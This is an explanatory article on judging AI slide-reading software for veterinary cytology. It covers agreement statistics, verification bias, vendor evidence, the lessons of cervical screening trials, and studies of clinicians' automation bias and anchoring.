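The rate at which software agrees with a laboratory leaves a wide range of possible accuracy. If the laboratory is right on 91% of slides for a yes-or-no question and the software agrees with it on 90%, the software could be right on anywhere from 81% to 99%. It is right on 81% if every disagreement falls on a slide the laboratory got right, and on 99% if the disagreements include all the laboratory's mistakes. If the software disagrees with the laboratory's right and wrong answers at the same rate, it is right on about 83%. Only histology or other evidence from outside the comparison can narrow the range.

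#### Two readers, one bad sample

The software and the pathologist can also both be wrong because they examine the same sample. If the needle stopped in the fat beside a mast cell tumour, both will report fat, and the study will count this as agreement even though they missed the tumour. A test on shared slides measures how well the software reads a slide, which is only part of how well the clinic diagnoses the lump.

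A comparison also misses some mistakes when the pathologist and the AI read the same scan. ACVIM (2024), the research programme of the American College of Veterinary Internal Medicine's annual forum, includes a Zoetis test of Imagyst on urine. The pathologists reviewed the samples digitally, so the test couldn't reveal material that the scanner had missed.

Researchers can avoid this by giving the readers separate preparations. For *Comparison of IDEXX SediVue Dx® urine sediment analyzer to manual microscopy*, Vasilatis, Cowgill and colleagues (2021) collected 443 urine samples from 420 dogs at a hospital. The analyser took 70 images of untreated urine in a cartridge, while people used a microscope to examine urine concentrated in a centrifuge. This design tests the whole method, but differences in the results may come from the preparation rather than the reading.

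Preparation alone can noticeably change the result. In another Zoetis abstract from the 2024 ACVIM programme, staff prepared 213 urine samples in two ways, by the Imagyst method and by a reference laboratory's. The same two pathologists examined both preparations under the microscope, without software and without knowing which was which. Their results fell into the same category 76.6–88.9% of the time, depending on what they were counting. Some of the disagreement probably came from reading each sample twice, as in the yeast study.

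### Cytology against histology

Histology can show which reader was right, but studies that use it report very different accuracy rates for cytology. Clinician's Brief's figure for skin masses is 91%. In the study by Bonsembiante and others, readers using a microscope were right in only 65–78% of cases.

These figures aren't directly comparable. The samples may have differed in difficulty, and studies can differ in how strictly they define a correct answer. For example, reporting "round cell tumour" for a plasma cell tumour is correct if the researchers score the broad type, but not if they require the exact diagnosis. The lower figures are a reason not to treat a pathologist's reading of an aspirate as the truth, and the same caution applies to any software that learned from such readings.

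Which lumps get histology can also distort the results. Suppose 100 of 200 lumps are tumours and 100 are harmless, and cytology correctly identifies 90% of each group. It reports 100 lumps as tumours, ten of which are harmless, and 100 as harmless, ten of which are tumours. Surgeons remove all the lumps reported as tumours but only 20 of those reported as harmless, say two tumours and 18 harmless lumps.

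| | All 200 lumps | The 120 lumps with histology |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours that cytology found | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 92 (98%) |
| Harmless lumps that cytology cleared | 90 of 100 (90%) | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| Overall agreement with histology | 90% | 90% |

The overall agreement is right, but the sensitivity is too high and the specificity too low. Missed tumours that are still in the dogs have not been sent to a pathologist, so they are not counted. This matters most for reports of a harmless lump, which rarely lead to histology. Researchers can partly correct for this by following those dogs for several months to see whether the lump grows.

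Some conditions need a reference standard other than histology. Mpairamoglou and colleagues write that the final diagnosis of *Malassezia* dermatitis depends on whether the dog improves with antifungal treatment. They cite earlier work in which about half of the allergic dogs with at least one yeast on a tape strip responded, although some of those dogs also received antibacterial treatment. Even if software found every yeast on a slide, the vet might still not know whether yeast was causing the itch.

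### The evidence for veterinary systems

Zoetis staff have presented several tests of Imagyst as abstracts at the ACVIM forum. The skin test appears in ACVIM (2023) and the urine test in the 2024 programme. ACVIM publishes these abstracts without peer review.

| System and task | Samples | Reference standard | Exclusions | Who ran the test | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagyst: cells, bacteria and yeast from skin and ears (ACVIM, 2023) | 218 slides, dogs and cats | Three pathologists, each reading alone | None stated | Zoetis | Sensitivity 77–92%, specificity 73–92% |
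| Imagyst: cells, crystals and bacteria in urine (ACVIM, 2024) | 175 samples, some artificial | Consensus of two pathologists | None stated | Zoetis | Sensitivity 73–98%, specificity 76–99% |
| Liverpool software: seven canine tumours (Attini and colleagues) | 28 cases | Diagnoses on which pathologists agreed | Poorly differentiated tumours, poor slides, disputed cases | Attini and colleagues | 26 of 28 correct on whole slides |
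| AI Masses: lumps and lymph nodes | **Company data on file** | Company data on file | Company data on file | Zoetis | Zoetis claims accuracy on the basis of unpublished studies |

The two Imagyst abstracts contain little about lumps. Software has to recognise an object to detect yeast or neutrophils, but to diagnose a lump it has to decide which of several similar cell types fills the slide and whether those cells explain the lump. Good results on ear swabs therefore don't show that the software will perform well on mast cell tumours.

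Zoetis's claim for AI Masses may be accurate, but an outsider can't check how many lumps of each type the company tested, how many slides it left out or what reference standard it used. IDEXX's figure of "up to 20x more cells" for the inVue Dx doesn't measure accuracy.

The Liverpool test is the only one in the table that included tumours and has published details, and it had 28 cases. The software it tested isn't one of the commercial analysers, so its score doesn't show how well those analysers perform.

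#### Reading the Imagyst figures

The skin abstract gives ranges that cover several kinds of object. A specificity of 73% means the software reports an object on 27 of every 100 slides where the pathologists found none. The abstract doesn't show whether that object is yeast, a type of bacteria or a type of white blood cell. A false report of bacteria could lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

It also doesn't report how many slides contained each object. If 20 of the 218 slides had yeast and the software found it on 18 of them, the sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%.

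The urine abstract refers to a table of results, but the table's caption is for version 2.0 of the dermatology software, and its rows are skin findings. The table lists a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 87% for *Malassezia*, without the number of slides. The only breakdown of the urine results is a positive predictive value of 91% for bacteria, which depends on the mix of samples tested.

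Both abstracts conclude that the software was comparable to pathologists, but neither reports how well the pathologists agreed with each other. Three pathologists independently read every slide in the skin test, so this could have been calculated. The skin test abstract also doesn't explain how Zoetis combined readings that differed. Counting an object as present if any one pathologist saw it would produce a different score from requiring two or all three to see it.

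The abstract also does not identify the readers. Three of its four authors, all Zoetis staff, are board-certified clinical pathologists. If they read the slides, they had a professional interest in the result, even if they didn't know the software's answers.

### How the design of a test raises the score

Researchers can report every number honestly and still produce a score that a clinic won't match.

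**Typical cases.** Attini and colleagues used typical examples, which probably raised the Liverpool score. Suppose software is right on 95% of straightforward slides and 60% of difficult ones. If 80% of a clinic's slides are straightforward, the software will be right on 88% overall, but it will score 95% on a test with only straightforward slides.

Artificial samples can have the same effect. For the urine test, Zoetis made some samples by adding material such as red cells from whole blood to donor urine. This provides enough positive samples to test rare findings. But fresh cells from a blood tube may be easier to recognise than cells that have spent hours in a diseased bladder, and the researchers can add plenty of them. A better test would report the natural and artificial samples separately.

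Leaving out poor slides removes the samples that readers are most likely to get wrong. In the invented clinic data at the start, sensitivity was 90% among readable samples but 75% when non-diagnostic ones counted as misses. If an abstract doesn't mention exclusions, the study may have had none, or it may have dropped the poor slides before the count began. A clear report would state how many samples arrived and account for each one excluded.

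If the three pathologists on a panel are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make mistakes independently, their majority answer will be right 97% of the time. Perfect software would therefore agree with 90% of one pathologist's answers and 97% of the panel's. This part of the increase in agreement is legitimate because it comes from using a better reference standard, even though the software is the same.

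When researchers discard slides that the panel can't agree on, they often remove the ones a vet would also find hard. It would be better to keep these slides and report the software's results on them separately. The panels also differ between tests. Imagyst's skin test used three readers, its 2024 urine test used a consensus of two, and a test on 119 blood smears used two readers from a group of four, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

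Neal and colleagues explain that developers commonly pick 80% of their images at random for training and keep 20% for testing. If all the images came from one institution, the training and test images share its stain, scanner and patients. That's fine for software that only this institution will use. For a product sold to thousands of clinics, Neal and colleagues recommend data from many sources, because even subtle differences between sources can reduce performance.

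ACVIM (2025) reports a test of version 2.0 of the urine software, this time with three pathologists. The 175 samples include the same numbers of dogs and cats as the year before, which could be a coincidence or could mean that Zoetis reused the samples. Reuse allows a fair comparison between versions if the developers didn't look at the earlier mistakes. If they used those mistakes to correct the software, the new score would be higher than the software would get on new samples.

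A company that runs its own test chooses the cases, the cut-offs and whether to publish. Journal publication usually makes the methods easier to inspect, but it doesn't remove this influence. The 2020 paper on parasite eggs by Nagamori and colleagues had co-authors from Zoetis and another company, Techcyte, but it described the scanning area in enough detail for readers to see why the system missed eggs at the edge, which the abstracts have no room to do.

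### Compared with whom?

Software makers can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that few clinics have a pathologist on site, so the alternative is often a busy vet or nurse with limited training. *Use of urinalysis during baseline diagnostics in dogs and cats*, a survey of how practices test urine, found that 67% of participants who sent samples to outside laboratories did so because they lacked the expertise to examine them. The survey covered urine rather than lumps, but reading an aspirate is hardly easier. Human medicine has stricter rules about who may perform such tests.

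A conventional classifier also gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, unless someone changes the program. None of the 12 examiners in the yeast study was that consistent across all the slides and numbers of fields. Nagamori and colleagues give consistency as one reason for developing Imagyst for faecal samples, where they wanted results to depend less on the examiner's skill.

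Software that called every lump a lipoma would be perfectly consistent but often wrong. An AI result may also change if the clinic rescans the slide, selects a different area or makes a second smear from the same lump, so a useful measure of consistency would include those steps.

Speed is a stronger argument. Mpairamoglou and colleagues estimated that a person needs about four minutes to examine 50 fields at high magnification, so they considered examining more impractical. Software can examine several hundred, and the vet gets the result while the animal is still there to sample again.

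The two Imagyst abstracts can't show whether software reads slides better than a general practitioner, because the only human readings they used came from pathologists. The yeast study gives a rough idea of what experience adds. On the 12 "itchy" slides, after 50 fields, the five experienced examiners repeated their own answers 83% of the time and the seven less experienced ones 79%. The gap is small, but it measures consistency on one simple task, whereas naming a tumour takes knowledge that people can't gain from an hour's training.

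A direct test would have general practitioners, pathologists and the software read the same unselected aspirates, and would check their readings against histology or follow-up. It would also have to record what each reader does when unsure, because a less accurate reader may still produce better outcomes.

A vet who is less accurate than the software can still reduce mistakes by sending difficult slides to a pathologist. Suppose the software is right on 85 of 100 slides, a pathologist on 92 and the vet on 75. The vet recognises 40 slides as difficult, including 20 of the 25 that he or she would get wrong, and sends them to the pathologist. The vet makes five mistakes on the 60 slides kept in the clinic, and the pathologist makes about three on the other 40. The total is about eight mistakes, compared with 15 if the clinic accepts every AI report.

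The software could do as well or better if the clinic sent its doubtful reports to a pathologist too. That would depend on whether the vet, having read the AI report, can still pick out the slides that need a second look.

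## What cervical screening has learned about machine-read slides

Laboratories began using software to help read cervical smears in the 1990s, so cervical screening has a much longer record than veterinary AI reports. Screening programmes produce huge numbers of slides, few of which contain serious abnormalities. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) found moderate or severe cell changes in only 1.22% of samples from about 73,000 women in Greater Manchester. Searching each slide by hand for a few abnormal cells, and usually finding none, is slow and tiring.

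Laboratories also report their findings in standard categories, so researchers can compare readings from different places. The categories in the Bethesda System run from negative through low-grade and high-grade lesions to cancer. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the devices before laboratories can use them and publishes some of the evidence.

### Four ways to divide the work

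Neal and colleagues give PAPNET as an early example of AI in cytology. It picked out images of suspicious cells and showed them to a person on a screen. With later systems, such as the ThinPrep Imaging System and FocalPoint GS, the reader looks through a microscope instead. The software finds the fields most likely to contain abnormal cells, and the motorised microscope moves to each one.

FocalPoint can also rank whole slides by how abnormal they appear. It marks about a fifth of them "no further review", and the laboratory can report those as negative without anyone looking at the cells.

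The current design shows the reader a gallery of images taken from the slide. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes one such system, made by Hologic, which the agency authorised in January 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN210035*. Genius scans a slide with 5,000 to 100,000 cells and selects 30 images of cells or clusters, with another 30 available on request. It arranges them in rows by likely category, next to an image of the whole sample that the reader can zoom into. The reader makes the diagnosis.

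| Design | What the software does | When a person must examine the whole slide |
|---|---|---|
| PAPNET | Selects images of suspicious cells | When any image looks abnormal |
| ThinPrep Imaging System, FocalPoint GS | Takes the reader to selected fields | When any field contains abnormal cells |
| FocalPoint "no further review" | Releases the lowest-risk slides as negative | Never, unless the laboratory rechecks some of them |
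| Genius | Shows a gallery beside the full image | When the reader is still uncertain after viewing the entire gallery and the digital images |

"No further review" is the only AI result that is accepted without checking the slide, and it applies only to slides that look normal. None of these systems can report a cancer without a person looking at the cells.

Under the rules for the other designs, the reader checks the whole slide only if something looks abnormal or doubtful, so a reader who confidently mistakes an abnormal cell for a normal one will not look further.

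### The trial behind Genius

Hologic's trial used 1,994 slides at four American laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams, each with one cytologist and one pathologist, read every slide three times, once by hand, once with the ThinPrep Imaging System and once with Genius. A separate panel of three teams set the reference standard by majority vote, and its pathologists examined unresolved slides together. The results below are for the 1,960 slides the panel considered adequate.

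| | By hand | ThinPrep Imaging System | Genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality: sensitivity | 90.1% | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| Any abnormality: specificity | 92.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| High-grade lesion or cancer: sensitivity | 74.0% | 77.9% | 81.5% |
| High-grade lesion or cancer: specificity | 97.2% | 96.6% | 94.8% |

The teams found more of the serious lesions with Genius than by hand, but they also raised more false alarms. They always read the slides by hand first and with Genius last, with at least 14 days between rounds. The researchers shuffled the slides between rounds, but some memory of them could still have improved the teams' results with Genius.

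Results differed widely between laboratories, which the averages don't show. Sensitivity for high-grade lesions and cancer rose most at the laboratory that had been weakest at manual reading, from 54.4% by hand to 83.8% with Genius. But it fell from 87.4% to 77.5% at the laboratory that had been strongest.

Individual readers differed too. Two cytologists at the same laboratory used Genius on the same 494 slides. For any abnormality, one had a sensitivity of 85.5% and a specificity of 95.5%, and the other had a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 72.6%. The software had selected the same cells for both, so the difference came from how each cytologist judged those cells.

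A smaller test suggests that the gallery seldom leaves out abnormal cells. Hologic scanned 30 abnormal slides nine times each, and three cytologists examined every gallery. In all 810 readings, they marked at least one abnormal cell. For slides with cancer, they marked a cell as cancer in 92% of readings. Most misses in the main trial were therefore probably errors in interpreting the cells shown, although a test of 30 slides can't rule out rare cases in which the gallery omits abnormal cells.

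The trial provides less evidence about cancer than about high-grade lesions. The teams read slides with cancer 96 times by each method. They called the slide negative four times with Genius and once by hand, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The FDA also set a workload limit. American cytologists may screen at most 100 slides by hand in a working day of at least eight hours. A Genius reading counts as half a slide, so the maximum is 200, or 144 seconds each over eight hours. If the cytologist also examines the whole glass slide, the case counts as one and a half slides. A supervisor must set a lower limit for anyone whose performance calls for it, and reassess the limits every six months.

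Reading times can fall sharply as people get used to a system. In *Assessment of Efficacy and Accuracy of Cervical Cytology Screening With Artificial Intelligence*, an early study of a Chinese system called AICyte, pathologists averaged 55 seconds per case for the first 3,000 cases and 13 seconds for the last 6,000. They may have become more skilled or less careful, and it isn't possible to tell which from the times alone.

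### The MAVARIC trial

Kitchener and colleagues tested assisted reading in routine NHS screening between 2006 and 2009, using the ThinPrep and FocalPoint imagers. They randomised 72,837 samples. Laboratories read 48,271 of them both by hand and with an imager, and the other 24,566 only by hand.

When the two readings differed, doctors acted on the worse result. This protected women whose lesions one method had missed and let the researchers count those misses. Women were sent for colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, if they had high-grade changes, or if they had low-grade changes and tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. The main outcome was the detection of CIN2+, meaning precancerous changes of at least grade 2, or cancer.

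Reading with an imager had a relative sensitivity of 0.92 for CIN2+ (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.95), meaning that people found 92 cases with an imager for every 100 they found by hand. LabMedica's *Manual cytology preferred to automatic method* gives the absolute difference as 6.3 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that assisted reading found roughly 72% of the known cases and manual reading 79%, so manual reading also missed about a fifth of them. Neither percentage accounts for lesions that both methods missed.

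In most of the cases missed with an imager, the imager had directed the reader to the abnormal cells, but the reader hadn't recognised them. The rule about examining the whole slide couldn't help, because it applies only after the reader has noticed something abnormal.

Readers got through an estimated 60–80% more slides a day with an imager, but the cost per case of CIN2+ was almost the same, at £2,892 with an imager and £2,838 by hand. Kitchener and colleagues concluded that there weren't enough grounds to recommend automation. They said they would reconsider if later evidence resolved the concern about sensitivity and showed much better value for money.

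FocalPoint marked 22% of slides "no further review", and these contained only 3.1% of the detected cases of CIN2+. If 1.5% of women have CIN2+, as in the trial, 10,000 slides would include about 150 cases. The software would release 2,200 slides without further review and miss about five cases, or one in every 470 slides released. Among the other 7,800 slides, about one in 54 would have CIN2+. According to LabMedica, the software would have missed under 1% of cases if laboratories had used it only for routine screening samples.

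The software may have done well here because it only had to pick out the fifth of slides least likely to show disease, and could leave every doubtful slide to a person.

The results of the MAVARIC trial in Manchester and Hologic's Genius trial seem to conflict on whether imagers help. In the Genius trial, the ThinPrep Imaging System raised sensitivity for serious lesions from 74.0% to 77.9%, but in MAVARIC, assisted reading did worse than manual reading. One possible reason is that people look harder when they see abnormal cells more often. High-grade lesions and cancers made up 15% of the adequate slides in the Genius trial, about 12 times the share of moderate and severe changes in MAVARIC.

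The trials also used different reference standards. Hologic's was a panel that read the same slides as the teams, while MAVARIC, which combined the results of two imagers, used colposcopy and tissue findings. MAVARIC is the better guide to how assisted reading performs in everyday screening, but its technology is now old.

### Newer systems

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, tested AICyte on atypical glandular cells, which are rare and hard to recognise. These cells can be a sign of cancer in the cervix or the lining of the womb, but they can also look like harmless or squamous changes. The 485 cases consisted of 185 with atypical glandular cells, 100 with squamous lesions and 200 negatives.

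Three pathologists with 10 to 20 years' experience read each case from 20 images that the AICyte software had selected. The most experienced had already read all the slides under the microscope, taking an average of 137 seconds per slide. With AICyte, the average fell to 44 seconds.

The final AICyte diagnosis was the one given by at least two of the three pathologists, and it matched the original report in 95.1% of cases. In practice, though, one person may read the slide instead of a panel. The pathologist who used both methods gave the same category with both in 83.1% of cases. With AICyte, the three pathologists' rates of reporting atypical glandular cells ranged from 30% to 38% of cases.

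The panel flagged all 111 women whose tissue showed a high-grade lesion or cancer, a sensitivity of 100%. However, the researchers had selected the cases by their original reports. Only 13 women with negative reports had tissue results, all benign, so the study contained no known cancers that the original readers had missed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated sensitivity. They declare no conflicts of interest, although their affiliations include the company that makes AICyte.

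Less experienced readers may gain more from software assistance. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial with slides from 1,920 women at four Chinese centres. Four cytopathologists with one to three years' experience read the slides with and without the software.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
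| Readers alone | 71.3% | 85.1% |
| Readers with software | 85.7% | 86.5% |
| Software alone | 91.8% | 84.0% |

Readers found more abnormalities with the software than without it, but they still missed more than the software did alone. They evidently overruled some of its correct findings, though they also removed some false alarms. The reference standard was the opinion of senior cytopathologists, so the trial can't show whether the software, the readers and the senior cytopathologists all missed the same lesions.

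*Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (2025) makes a clearer case for keeping a person involved. In community screening, its software had about the same sensitivity as senior cytopathologists (87.8% versus 85.4%) but a lower specificity (83.1% versus 90.1%). Among 1,000 women without disease, the software would raise 169 false alarms and the cytopathologists would raise 99.

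### Where the NHS stands

Since MAVARIC, all four UK screening programmes have switched to testing samples for HPV first and examining cells mainly from the positive ones. This leaves fewer slides to read, but they come from women at higher risk.

The UK National Screening Committee had not recommended digital cervical cytology for routine use by July 2026, according to the Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS) position paper *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026). The committee's *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026) show that it has put a summary of the evidence on its workplan for 2026 to 2027. The committee's research group has also advised on a proposed evaluation in North Bristol. Scotland has approved the technology in principle, provided that a validation shows it is no worse than current practice.

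Staff shortages are a large part of the argument for adoption. A 2024 survey found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology posts in England, Scotland and Wales. In a model of the English programme, Genius cuts the time spent reading and reporting 479,125 slides a year by an estimated 69%, from 103,151 hours to 31,842.

The model assumes that Genius and manual reading are equally accurate, but in MAVARIC assisted reading was less accurate than manual reading. It also leaves out much of the work of scanning, training and installation. The IBMS, which discussed the evidence with Hologic in 2024, thinks there is enough evidence to introduce such systems under controlled conditions with independent evaluation. It wants trained staff to remain responsible for every result, and manual microscopy to stay available for unsuitable slides and system failures.

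### What veterinary clinics can use

A clinic can set a written rule for when someone must look at the cells. The Genius rule that a reader must view the entire gallery would work for any analyser that displays the cells behind its finding. But the abnormal cells were visible in most of MAVARIC's misses, so a clinic's rule also needs triggers that don't depend on the reader spotting a problem, such as a lump that keeps growing.

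Clinics can also recheck a sample of the reports they would otherwise accept. Kitchener and colleagues thought laboratories might keep some rapid manual review for quality control even with "no further review". A small sample can easily miss rare errors. If one released slide in 470 contains a missed lesion, a laboratory that rereads 100 slides has an 81% chance of finding no errors. Wrong reports are probably more common for animal lumps, so a smaller sample can detect them. If 5% of a clinic's "harmless" reports were wrong, rereading the slides for 59 of them, picked at random, would give a pathologist a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

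A daily limit on slides would make little difference to a vet who reads two or three a day. The FDA's way of counting is still useful because it counts an assisted reading as work and a further look at the glass as additional work. A clinic that buys an analyser to save time has to keep some of the saved time for checking slides, or its vets will accept most reports by default.

### Where the comparison breaks down

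The accuracy figures don't transfer to veterinary slides, because cervical systems read one kind of specimen prepared in one way, while vets spread cells by hand and take them from almost any tissue. Hologic's Genius system accepts only ThinPrep slides, made on one of three types of processor and coloured with the company's own stain. The processor deposits the cells in a defined spot, and Hologic checked on 223 slides that the scanner covered all of it. The scanner also captures more than 24 micrometres of depth, so it can show thick clusters that would be blurred in a single-level scan.

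Even within cervical screening, software can make errors when the mix of patients changes. *Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography* describes software that could mistake navicular cells, which are harmless, for low-grade lesions. The developers gave navicular cells their own category, and performance improved most at a centre with younger patients, who have more of these cells.

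The task also differs, because a screening reader looks for any abnormality and other tests then establish what it is, whereas software that reads samples from lumps has to identify the type of tumour.

Cervical screening also gives many women a second chance to have a missed lesion found, because precancerous changes usually take years to become cancer and the programme invites women back at regular intervals. If each round missed 20% of lesions and the misses were unrelated, two rounds would miss only 4%. The true figure would be higher, because a lesion that sheds few cells is hard to find in every round. If a vet wrongly accepts a report that a dog's lump is harmless, there is no second check unless the vet arranges to see the dog again.

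## Why clinicians trust the report too much or too little, and what helps

Accurate software doesn't guarantee accurate diagnoses, because a person still decides whether to accept its findings. The inexperienced cytopathologists in the Chinese trial overruled some of their software's correct findings. People also follow software when it is wrong.

### Four effects of seeing a report

Suppose a vet looks at a smear and correctly thinks the cells are mast cells, but the AI report gives histiocytoma, so the vet accepts the report and sends the dog home untreated. Psychologists call this an error of commission.

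Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which the vet misses something because the report doesn't mention it. For example, the software may correctly find inflammation in a sample but be unable to detect bacteria. If the vet then doesn't search the slide for bacteria as they normally would, an infection may go untreated.

Anchoring occurs when seeing a number shifts a person's own estimate towards it. For example, a vet who would have estimated that 20% of the cells in a lymph node were large sees 60% in the report and settles on 40%. The vet hasn't accepted the report's figure, but it has still changed the estimate, perhaps enough for the vet to suspect lymphoma rather than a reactive node.

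False confirmation happens when the software repeats the vet's own mistake. For example, a vet might mistake pale mast cells on a badly stained slide for histiocytes, and the software might misread the same cells and report histiocytoma. Reassured, the vet drops the idea of asking a pathologist. This error is the hardest to catch because the vet and the report agree, so nothing prompts anyone to look again.

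### Planted errors in animal samples

*Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment closest to veterinary cytology. Ten pathology experts labelled cells in three sets of 20 images. Two sets showed loose cells from horses' lungs. The experts sorted the cells by type in one set, to diagnose asthma, and graded them in the other, to assess bleeding. The third set showed tissue from canine mast cell tumours, in which the experts looked for mitotic figures (dividing cells), which pathologists count to grade a tumour.

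The experts first labelled every image without help. At least two weeks later, they corrected a set of labels on the same images. The researchers told them that a computer had made the labels, but not that some were deliberately wrong.

| Planted error | Experts right without labels | Experts right when correcting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma: wrong cell type | 86% | 78% |
| Asthma: missing label | 84% | 78% |
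| Lung bleeding: wrong grade | 59% | 57% |
| Lung bleeding: missing label | 28% | 10% |
| Mitotic figure without a label, easy to spot | 66% | 41% |
| False mitotic figure, easy to reject | 86% | 29% |
| False mitotic figure, hard to reject | 74% | 16% |

The false mitotic figures had the largest effect. Working alone, the experts marked only 14% of the easiest ones as dividing cells, but when the same cells were already labelled, they left 71% of the labels in place. These are errors of commission. The experts also made errors of omission when labels were missing. They were less likely to find an unlabelled dividing cell when someone else had apparently finished the labelling than when they worked unaided.

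The effect was much smaller for the horse asthma cells, which are easy to tell apart, than where the decision was difficult and the cells were rare. The effect on naming a round cell tumour is probably somewhere in between, since the cells are plentiful but the types can look alike.

The computer labels also made experts more accurate and faster. Agreement with the reference labels rose from 0.73 to 0.84 for asthma, from 0.47 to 0.59 for lung bleeding and from 0.43 to 0.70 for mitotic figures, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Time per image fell from 338 to 111 seconds for mitotic figures and from 106 to 15 seconds for asthma. However, the researchers had made the computer labels by adding errors to the reference labels, so an expert who left most of them unchanged was bound to score well. With real software, the gain would depend on how accurate its labels were.

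Marzahl and colleagues don't say how many of the participants were vets, though most of the researchers worked at veterinary institutes. The participants were also experts, and a general practitioner might accept more of the planted errors, or might have missed the same cells anyway.

### Estimating tumour cells with and without AI

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) used real software and the errors it naturally made. They asked 25 pathologists, two trainee pathologists and one other member of pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience.

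Pathologists routinely estimate what proportion of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test on the tumour can give a false negative if the proportion is too low. They usually do this by eye, since counting takes too long, and their estimates vary widely.

The 20 test images came from three public collections of breast and bowel cancer tissue. They included overstained areas, dead tissue and tumours full of immune cells. The participants estimated all 20 alone, then again at least two weeks later with the AI's percentage on screen. The screen also showed one typical tumour cell and one typical normal cell from the image, and they could switch on coloured dots showing how the software had classified each cell. The software was trained on only one of the three collections. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on the rest.

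For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran at the top of the screen, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. Participants could still enter an estimate after that.

| Average error, in percentage points | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The participants' estimates were more accurate with the AI, and the difference was statistically significant. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, because everyone worked alone first and then with the AI.

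#### Correct estimates that became wrong

To count errors of commission, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. An estimate was right if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), the AI was wrong and the participant went from a right estimate made alone to a wrong one. In another 29, the AI was right and the participant went from wrong to right.

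The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those that were wrong from the start and those for which the AI was right, neither of which could have become an error of this kind. *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026) incorrectly describes it as seven in every 100 cases in which the pathologist had started out correct. The rate must have been higher than 7% among estimates that started out right and were followed by wrong AI advice, but the researchers don't report how many of these there were.

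However, the AI may not have caused all 38 errors. People's estimates of the same image vary from day to day, and someone who first answered 27% could easily answer 23% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no second round without AI to measure how often this happens.

The advice therefore brought the estimates closer to the truth on average, but of the 67 changes that crossed the threshold, 38 were wrong and 29 were right. That difference could be due to chance. Still, vets have to make yes-or-no decisions about treatment, and an average improvement of two or three percentage points doesn't guarantee that those decisions will be better.

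#### Time pressure

Correct estimates became wrong equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 estimates in each case. But the wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the time pressure of the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak. Each average comes from only 19 estimates that varied widely, and a gap of this size could arise by chance. The evidence that people rely on the AI more when hurried is better, because it comes from all the images. The researchers measured reliance as

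*R* = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

where *I* is a participant's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's and *F* is the final one. The vet who moved from 20% to 40% after seeing 60% would score 0.5. A score of 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting the AI's number. In the 2024 analysis, average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a significant difference.

#### Anchoring and experience

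Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment for anchoring. They fitted an equation that predicts the final estimate from the participant's own earlier estimate and the AI's:

*F* = constant + 0.55 × *I* + 0.44 × *A*

If two participants started with the same estimate but one saw an AI number ten points higher, the equation predicts that this participant's final estimate would be 4.4 points higher. The weight given to the AI's number was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

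Moving towards advice can be sensible. If two equally good estimates have unrelated errors, it makes sense to average them, giving each a weight of about half. The stronger evidence of a problem is that participants also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although they moved less.

The equation probably overstates the AI's influence. The AI's number and the participant's second estimate both depend on what is in the image, so they would have been somewhat related even if the participant hadn't seen the AI's number. A second round without AI would have settled this too.

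More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level experience scale, so it was 0.18 lower for a person with over 15 years' experience than for one with under five. Only two participants were in the least experienced group, so the figure for beginners is uncertain. People who were more confident working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident working with it relied on it more. This last result doesn't show that confidence leads to reliance, since following the AI may have made them more confident.

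Clinicians who rely less on the AI also use less of its correct advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced practitioners may underuse accurate software, so a clinic can't solve the problem just by leaving the decision to its most senior vet.

#### Agreement with one's own error

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) examines estimates from this experiment that were wrong by more than five percentage points both before and after the participant saw the AI's number. In 78 cases, the AI had supported the participant's mistake with an estimate that was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the participant's own. In another 139 cases, the AI's estimate was more than 15 points away.

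When the AI's estimate was close to the participant's wrong estimate, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the participant's own had 0.25, compared with 0.43 and 0.47 when it was far away. Participants were also more confident when the AI agreed with them (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24). Time pressure didn't strengthen this effect and may have weakened it slightly, perhaps because hurried participants moved towards the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

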